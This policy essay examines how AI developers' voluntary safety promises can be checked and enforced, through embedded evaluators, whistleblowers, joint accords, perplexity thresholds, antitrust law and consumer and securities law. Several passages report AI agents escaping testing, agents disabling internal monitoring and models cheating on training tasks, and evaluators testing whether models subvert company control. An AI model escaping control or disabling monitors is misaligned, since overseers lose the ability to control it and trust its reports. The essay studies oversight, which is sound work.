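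Reviewers also run out of time. The three outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they considered the agents significantly less reliable than human researchers.

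### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator embedded in a company can examine material without waiting for the company to select it. METR tried this in two three-week exercises, one at Anthropic in early 2026 and one at OpenAI that summer, with Redwood Research. Both found weaknesses in the systems the companies use to monitor their own AI agents. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal that it had done so.

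On 12 September, Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan for pacing AI development, and Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of these, with Apollo and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, have the most detailed public terms.

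| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert the company's control of them, and whether anyone would notice | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Size and length | Six people, no end date reported | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
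| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI rules on further requests |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
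| Publication | No approval needed | Two public reports | A public report, with nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may object publicly | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable; Apollo may explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |

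OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but a second, broader assessment depends on further agreement. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

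Anthropic's terms apply only to METR. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval to publish. NDTV reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce addresses part of this worry by refusing payment, but OpenAI still approves the people Transluce sends.

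A company can also soften a finding by delaying its publication. In September OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*), and its November protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for a security hole but not for a skipped test, which customers might want to know about before the launch. Press accounts of Anthropic's agreement mention no right to delay METR's findings. As with secret notices, a drafter should allow delay only for flaws that somebody could exploit, and should limit its length.

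#### Whether an evaluator could report a hidden departure

METR could probably report an unannounced departure from a safety commitment at Anthropic. It may publish on incidents and safety practices without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and a broken safety commitment is surely a matter of safety practice. Anthropic could remove customer data or a detail of a model's design from the report, but it could not veto the finding. The agreement would be clearer if it listed unannounced departures among the things METR may report.

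Outside checking is much weaker at OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a promised test, Apollo can't publish anything based on that conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, which its access may not allow. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce could not publish a finding about an internal-only model, but its full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could then act on the finding, though the public might never learn why.

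#### The promise of employee-like access

Critics immediately said OpenAI had given less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scopes and noted that no assessor could read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

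The argument grew sharper in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest training run of its kind, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a request that OpenAI had refused (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026), so outsiders can't yet judge who is right about the limits. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

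The critics are right about the original pledge, though. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for independent assessments of safety controls, and the agreements may well satisfy those commitments. But Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. It could have named the pledge in its announcement, said which parts it was not yet meeting, and given a date for meeting them. Outsiders discovered the shortfall anyway, because the evaluators had insisted on the right to publish the terms of their agreements.

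Companies do have reasons to limit access. An evaluator may work with several rivals and could carry secrets between them. METR also disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. To protect its secrets without hiding them from the people who are checking, Anthropic separated METR's team from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

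### Employees who come forward

A whistleblower, an insider who reports wrongdoing, can reveal what no evaluator thought to look for. Larkfield's six-day test became public because a former tester talked to a newspaper. But no one can count on a whistleblower coming forward, and an employee who sees only part of a project may be mistaken, for example if they know that one team skipped a test but not that another team ran it.

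The chance that someone reports a hidden departure depends heavily on how many employees know about it. If thirty know and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 79%, assuming they decide independently. If only three know, it is about 14%. Protecting employees from dismissal and lawsuits might double each person's chance of reporting, which would raise these figures to about 96% and 27%. A small group can therefore keep a departure secret fairly easily even when employees are well protected.

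But employees don't decide independently, because one dismissal can silence everyone who hears about it. In the autumn, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety employees. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was some form of improper information-sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the firings were justified, but expects them to make colleagues more cautious about talking to evaluators.

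Apollo's terms add to the difficulty, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. That may be enough for routine questions, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to report a concealed departure without losing their job. Anthropic's encouragement to talk to METR is better, but it is not a promise of anonymity.

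A company could promise that any employee may privately report a suspected departure from the commitment to the evaluator, that no confidentiality agreement forbids this, and that the evaluator will not reveal the employee's name. The evaluator could then look for documents that confirm the report, which would help when the employee knows only part of what happened. The public would also not have to rely on an anonymous accusation.

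### Checking Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is hard to check from outside. Outsiders learn when Anthropic releases a model, but the wait begins when training ends, which may be months earlier. Anthropic holds all the evidence listed in the table below.

| What the evaluator has to establish | Evidence | What would count as a breach |
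|---|---|---|
| Whether the rule covers the model | Internal test scores for this model and earlier ones | Exempting a model that clearly advances the frontier |
| When the 14 days began | Training logs | Counting from a date before training ended |
| What people used the model for | Access records, transcripts and the code it wrote | Any work on making future models more capable before the wait is over |
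| Whether the records are complete | Totals of computing use, and private interviews with staff | Capabilities work that someone kept out of the records |

METR could probably run this check under its October agreement, since the check would need neither customer data nor the model's architecture. METR could read a random sample of sessions instead of all of them. Suppose employees hold 10,000 sessions with the model during the wait, and 100 of those sessions break the rule. If METR reads 300 at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only ten break the rule, the chance falls to about 26%, so METR should also search specifically for sessions from the teams that build new models.

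Anthropic would break its promise if an engineer used the model on the ninth day to speed up the training of its successor, but not if a safety researcher used it that day to attack a monitoring system. It would be harder to judge a team that used the model to stop its successor from cheating on training tasks, because this would make the successor safer and probably more capable too. Anthropic could make its decision about such cases checkable by giving METR a list of the permitted safety projects before the wait begins.

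The rule starts when training ends, so it also doesn't clearly forbid engineers from using a nearly finished version of the model for capabilities research a week earlier. That would defeat much of the purpose of the wait. METR could report it, but would have trouble calling it a breach unless Anthropic extended the rule to earlier versions.

METR might also find that the records for two of the days are missing. It should then report that it can't tell whether Anthropic kept the promise, rather than that it found no violation. Anthropic could strengthen the rule by also promising to keep complete records. The missing days would then be a breach in themselves, so nobody at the company would be better off losing the evidence than showing it.

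## Making the promise jointly with rivals

METR could confirm that Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait, but that would not reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting. Anthropic's rivals could still start using their newest models on the day training ended. If they had all promised to wait too, Anthropic's disadvantage would be much smaller.

Adding a third developer, Cedar, to Aster and Birch shows how much a joint promise can reduce a company's losses. Before each release, all three decide whether to run their safety tests. Suppose a company that skips its tests takes 6 customers from each company that runs them. Each untested model also causes accidents and distrust, which harm each of the three companies as much as losing 5 customers. The table shows each company's gain or loss at one release, compared with the outcome if all three test.

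| Companies that skip | Result for each company that skips | Result for each company that tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | +7 | −11 |
| Two | −4 | −22 |
| Three | −15 | – |

Aster loses 15 if everyone skips testing. It loses 22 if it tests alone, 11 if Birch tests too, and nothing if Cedar joins them. So compared with everyone skipping, Aster is worse off testing alone but better off testing with even one partner.

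As in the two-company race, a company that signs can still gain 7 by cheating at each release, whatever the others do. Whether it expects to lose more than that later depends on who has joined and how the others respond to a departure.

### Who must sign before it takes effect

Suppose the agreement takes effect as soon as two companies sign, and Aster and Birch sign. Cedar stays out, because it gains 7 by taking their customers while they keep testing, compared with 0 at each release if it joined.

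Now suppose the agreement takes effect only when all three sign. If Cedar refuses, nobody is bound, everyone skips, and Cedar loses 15, so it has a good reason to sign. But the same rule lets any company block the agreement, including one that is careless, badly informed or under orders from its government.

Governments have faced both problems. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several have not ratified it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by only eleven countries, but they had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. It entered into force in 1989.

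AI companies could copy the Montreal rule by requiring signatures from developers that together hold, say, 80% of the computing power used to train frontier models before the agreement takes effect. No small company could then block the agreement, and the largest companies would know that it probably could not start without them. The drafters would need an outside estimate of each company's share, since a company that wanted to stay out could understate its own. If they also had the shares recalculated every year, the signatories could invite a developer that catches up later to join before its absence became a reason for others to leave.

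Companies could start publishing test results before everyone has signed, because doing so harms them little if rivals don't follow. They could hold back the promises that would harm them more until the agreement takes effect. A common start date also keeps Aster and Birch from each waiting for the other to begin, as they could if they made separate promises that depended on each other's conduct.

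### Whether one departure releases the rest

Suppose all three have signed and have ten releases ahead of them. Just before the first, Cedar's testers resign. Cedar announces that it will skip the tests for this release and resume them at the next.

The agreement could treat a departure in at least three ways. Under *full release*, any departure permanently frees everyone from the promise. Under a *matching step*, the others may skip their tests once and must then resume them. Under *consultation first*, the others stay bound while they discuss Cedar's reasons, and in this example they agree to keep testing.

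| Response | Aster and Birch, over ten releases | Cedar, over ten releases | Untested models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | −150 each | −150 | 30 |
| Matching step | −15 each | −15 | 3 |
| Consultation first | −11 each | +7 | 1 |

Under full release, a shortage of testers at one company results in thirty untested models. Once nobody is bound, each company gains 7 by skipping tests, and a company that resumed testing alone would lose 22 instead of 15. The three companies could negotiate a new agreement, but until they did, they would all keep skipping tests.

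The full-release rule is flawed because it frees Aster from its promise to Birch, although Birch has done nothing wrong. If Aster and Birch keep testing, each loses 11 when Cedar makes its one untested release, and if both stop, each loses 15. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties limits this kind of release. When one country seriously breaches a treaty among many, the others can end it by unanimous agreement. One of them may suspend it alone, towards everyone, only if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty.

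Full release also encourages concealment. Cedar gains 7 if it hides its shortage and nobody finds out, but loses 150 if it announces the shortage. Its incentive to keep quiet is therefore 157, compared with 22 under a matching step and zero under consultation.

Consultation has the opposite weakness, because Cedar gains 7 by departing and the others will soon want to depart too. The agreement should charge for a departure, as Larkfield's rewritten clause does. A payment of 10 towards independent testing would leave Cedar 3 worse off than if it had kept its promise, and Cedar would save only 10 by hiding the departure.

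Aster and Birch also need a way out if Cedar never returns. With these figures, they should keep testing without it. But if a company that skipped its tests took 12 customers from each rival instead of 6, Aster would lose 17 at every release by testing alongside Birch, and only 15 if everyone stopped testing. A workable clause could bind the others during two weeks of consultation, allow one matching step if the talks fail, and let them leave only if the departing company misses its return date. The consultation has to fit inside the notice period, or Cedar will have released its model before the talks end.

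### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the most prominent joint promise so far. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

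Companies that train and release frontier models agree to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
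3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said these layers should give people more confidence that each laboratory's technology will work as intended. They could if the companies build them well, but the accord sets no deadline for building them and no penalty for failing to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't create a common auditor or choose a testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one hired a demanding evaluator for a year and the other a friendly one for a week.

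None of the four layers covers departures, so a company doesn't have to tell the public or the other signatories that it has suspended a control, before or afterwards. If an outside auditor discovers the suspension, under the accord the auditor's report goes only to the company's own board committee. Anthropic could therefore learn from a newspaper that OpenAI had stopped using an auditor, or not learn of it at all.

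The accord is also closer to a set of separate promises than to a joint one. The companies say that each is responsible for its own technology, and write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. Nothing in those words makes Google's promise depend on Meta's. One company's departure therefore doesn't excuse another's, which protects the accord from the collapse in the three-company example. But a company that honours the accord has no assurance that the other five are doing so, and that assurance is what makes a joint promise easier to keep. Whether a regulator could hold a company to these words as a promise to consumers is a separate legal question.

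Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories could still adopt firmer rules without reopening the text, because they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. At one of those meetings, they could require any company that suspends one of its four layers to announce the suspension publicly in advance and give a date for restoring the layer.

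### The Paris Call

On 9 November, at President Macron's invitation, a different group signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. It included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. So Anthropic and OpenAI are bound by both texts, while their largest American rival is bound only by the accord.

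Sources differ on who signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). BetaKit counted six countries and ten companies, but the full text on Government.nl lists nine of each, including Japan and the United Kingdom, which BetaKit left out. The declaration is open to new endorsements, which may explain some of the difference. The discrepancy hardly matters for a statement of shared values, but if each company's duties depended on who else was bound, somebody would have to keep a dated list of signatories.

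The Paris text covers more ground than the accord. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, when outsiders can see the least. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare results across companies. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

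However, much of the wording leaves each company to decide what to do. Developers will support independent evaluation both "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that excluding them is consistent with its existing practice. The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires little of a company in a country without such standards.

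The declaration has no rule on departures, and its warning system would not cover them. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and other signs of serious harm. A company that skips a safety test has no incident to report, so if the test would have revealed a danger, the first alert might come after the harm. The drafters could have addressed this by adding suspended safeguards to the list of things worth reporting.

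Critics focused on enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). These criticisms may be too pessimistic about the parts that anyone can check, such as whether a company publishes its evaluations in the common format, but they are fair for the shutdown mechanisms, which nobody outside the companies will see.

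### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

Both texts commit companies to procedures, but neither limits how capable a model may become before its safeguards are ready. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit, under which developers would agree not to cross certain thresholds until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*). Pachocki thinks that AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities might then improve faster than monitoring does.

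Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, the same reasoning Aster uses in the three-company example.

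#### What perplexity measures

The thresholds would rest partly on each model's perplexity. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, a tester takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

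- log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N
- perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as choosing at random among four options. Lower scores are better.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the company's log-perplexity scores, which AI companies usually keep secret. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and later below 0.8. At about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics consistently, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47% as the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76, though what the models could do changed enormously.

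Perplexity has a practical advantage for a notice rule because developers can often forecast the final score of a large training run from smaller ones. A company could therefore announce before training that it expected to cross a threshold. Tests of dangerous abilities usually need a finished or nearly finished model. Perplexity also captures improvements in method that a limit on computing power would miss.

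#### Why the scores are hard to compare

Suppose the next word in a text is "unsafe". Aster's model treats it as one token and gives it a probability of 1/4, which is a log-perplexity of 1.39. Birch's model splits it into "un" and "safe" and gives each a probability of 1/2. The whole word again gets a probability of 1/4, so the two models predict it equally well, but Birch's log-perplexity per token is only 0.69. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) makes this objection, among others. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief has also said that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

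A tester can fix that difficulty fairly easily by dividing by the number of letters instead of the number of tokens, which gives Aster and Birch the same score. Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI measured its models on a private sample of its own code. Its rivals cannot run the same test unless OpenAI gives them the sample, and then one of them could train a model on it and get an excellent score. Using any single kind of text would also favour some companies, since a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than novels. An independent body could keep a varied secret collection and test every company's models on it, but the companies would have to give that body access to their unreleased models.

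The most serious problem would remain even if everyone used the same text. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, and companies then make the model much more capable by other means, such as teaching it to reason step by step. Pachocki acknowledges this. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of the progress made between those two models. Companies bound by such a limit could move their effort to later stages of training.

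It is also unclear how low a model's perplexity could go, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that near this floor, smaller reductions in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability. Thresholds at equal intervals would therefore allow increasingly large jumps in ability. Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful. It probably is useful as an early warning alongside tests of what finished models can do, but it would be a poor sole trigger for a demanding promise.

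#### What the proposal leaves open

Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the essay doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Pachocki did give an example of a milestone, a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning. The November 30 post makes monitoring the first test but leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It has no rule for a company that crosses a threshold early and doesn't address whether the others could then follow.

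OpenAI presented the measure as a way to carry out the accord's promise to establish standards, so the accord's meetings are an obvious place to settle these points. In a modest first version, the six signatories could give one evaluator their scores on a common text, agree on a threshold at which each must demonstrate its monitoring to that evaluator, and promise to give notice before starting any training run they expect to pass that threshold.

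### When restraint looks like a cartel

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements with each other. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European Union law has a similar rule. American courts condemn some kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

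An agreement to release models later, or to keep them below a certain level of ability, deprives customers of products they could otherwise buy. The companies would answer that they were protecting the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a comparable defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethical code barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this, holding that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making an argument close to the engineers'.

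Companies can also break competition law without discussing prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. AI companies that agreed to develop a technology more slowly than they could would be doing something similar, although they would be holding back a technology that might endanger people rather than one that protected them.

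Government encouragement doesn't fully protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case, the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a scheme gave oil companies no immunity. A president's signature on the accord is stronger evidence of approval than the oil companies had, but it doesn't change the Sherman Act.

In comments to the US Commerce Department in 2023, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety collaboration antitrust law permits. An exemption would go further by removing liability for specified conduct. Congress has passed narrow exemptions, including a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act also gives companies an antitrust defence when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervised. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used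 the Act to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

Lawyers who think companies don't need an antitrust exemption can point to how much the law already allows. Industries routinely write common safety standards, and courts usually weigh the benefits of those standards. Companies can hire auditors, share accident reports and agree on test methods without limiting what anyone sells. They may jointly ask Congress for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Each may also decide on its own to slow down after reading a rival's announcement. A company that is unsure about a planned agreement can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge it.

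This reasoning applies well to the accord's four layers but is less convincing for a shared ceiling on capability, which limits the product itself. The Justice Department's answer also wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. A public statement such as "we will pause if you do" also carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that publicly invited competitors to raise prices together.

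Competition law also limits how signatories can settle a departure. In the three-company example, Cedar could offer to stay away from Aster's and Birch's customers until its tests were complete. That would remove the harm to its rivals but divide up the market, which is among the clearest violations. A payment towards independent testing is safer. Signatories should also send confidential notices to an evaluator instead of to each other, since a notice may contain launch dates and other plans that competitors should not exchange.

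A narrow antitrust exemption could cover shared capability thresholds and agreed delays in training, but not prices, customers or sales terms. It should expire on a fixed date and require the companies to publish their agreement. Otherwise the largest developers could write a safety standard that suits their own models and keeps smaller rivals out.

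## Giving a company's own promise legal force

Larkfield voluntarily promised four weeks of outside testing. But if it gives testers six days with a model and lets customers believe the testers had four weeks, it has misled those customers, and there are laws against that. Most of the laws that apply to voluntary promises penalize companies whose actions don't match their statements. A company can avoid a mismatch by keeping its promise or by correcting its statement in time, so disclosing a departure can have very different legal consequences from hiding it.

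### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. As Jung (2026) explains in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, a practice is deceptive if it misleads a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, but it must show that the claim was likely to affect what customers did. Customers and rivals cannot sue under the Act.

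Since the 1990s the agency has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including many policies that no law had required them to publish. A first offence often costs a company little, because the usual remedy is an order to stop, but violating that order can be very expensive. Facebook settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

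Advance notice mainly protects a company against claims from people who can still act on it. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of renting out personal details it had promised to keep private, and of applying a rewritten policy to details it already held. If Larkfield announces a shorter test on 1 May, a customer who signs up on 10 May has little to complain about, but a hospital that paid for a year's access in January because of the four-week testing rule has a better case.

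#### Whether the FTC could enforce the White House Accord

The accord has no way to enforce itself, but section 5 of the FTC Act might supply one. The six companies told the public that they "are committed to" the four layers of controls and audits. The Western Journal also quotes them as saying that each company should develop its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". If a signatory had no outside auditor and no plan to hire one, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived customers who chose it for its safety.

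The wording makes that argument difficult. The companies wrote that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies points out that any government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove them false. The later sentence about being committed is firmer, but the accord has no deadline, so a company without an auditor could reply that it was still looking for one.

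The FTC would also have to connect the broken promise to consumers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters may never have heard of the audits, and most of the harm from a skipped biological weapons test would fall on people who are not customers.

It is also unclear whether the FTC wants to enforce such promises. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Yet the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over what they disclosed and how they contained their models, and it plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says the investigation covers potentially unfair or deceptive practices. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* reports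 that the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies for false claims about them.

The FTC would therefore have an easier case against a company that made a specific false statement, such as "an independent auditor tested our controls in October", than against one that merely neglected the accord.

#### The state lawsuits

States have their own deception laws, and some have already used them against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. California's case, filed on 16 November after the attack on Hugging Face, tests safety promises more directly.

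In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state says OpenAI instead ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state calls this unfair competition and a public nuisance. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

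California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each of the two named defendants would owe $200,000. If it instead counted a million customers who read a misleading assurance, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion.

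The case also shows why disclosure might worry a company's lawyers. Admitting something later does not make an earlier assurance true, and California is using OpenAI's own admissions as evidence. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the attorney general also cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Staying silent is also risky, since the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. A legislature could make disclosure safer by reducing the penalty for a company that promptly reports its own departure.

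### Misleading investors

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its statements about safety can also mislead investors. To win an ordinary securities fraud claim, an investor must show that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something important;
- it knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true;
- the investor relied on the statement, directly or through the share price, and lost money as a result.

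The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, can seek penalties without showing that any investor lost money. The rules for a prospectus are stricter, because investors who bought shares in the offering can recover losses caused by a false statement in it without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei states as fact that Anthropic has delayed pretraining. He also states an intention, that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. A company that abandons a plan has not committed fraud if it meant what it said at the time. American law further protects listed companies' statements about their plans if they add meaningful warnings, but not statements in an initial public offering. Anthropic has called the 14-day wait an experiment, which would make a fraud claim even harder.

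Shareholders' interests also make them poorly suited to enforcing the promise. Suppose Anthropic secretly started pretraining in December. Its shareholders might profit from the earlier model, and they could recover money only if the share price fell when this came out. Any compensation would go to them, not to anyone the model had harmed. If Anthropic announced the early start beforehand, people who bought shares after the announcement would have no claim, because they would have known.

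General warnings also give the company some legal protection, but not if it knows that the problem it warns about has already happened. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned in its offering documents of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and wrote that misalignment could have real-world consequences.

### Putting the promise in a contract

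A safety framework on a website is not normally a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. A customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. If Larkfield's agreement with a hospital includes the four-week rule and Larkfield tests for less time, the hospital can cancel or claim for its losses. It only has to prove that the testing was shorter, not that Larkfield lied.

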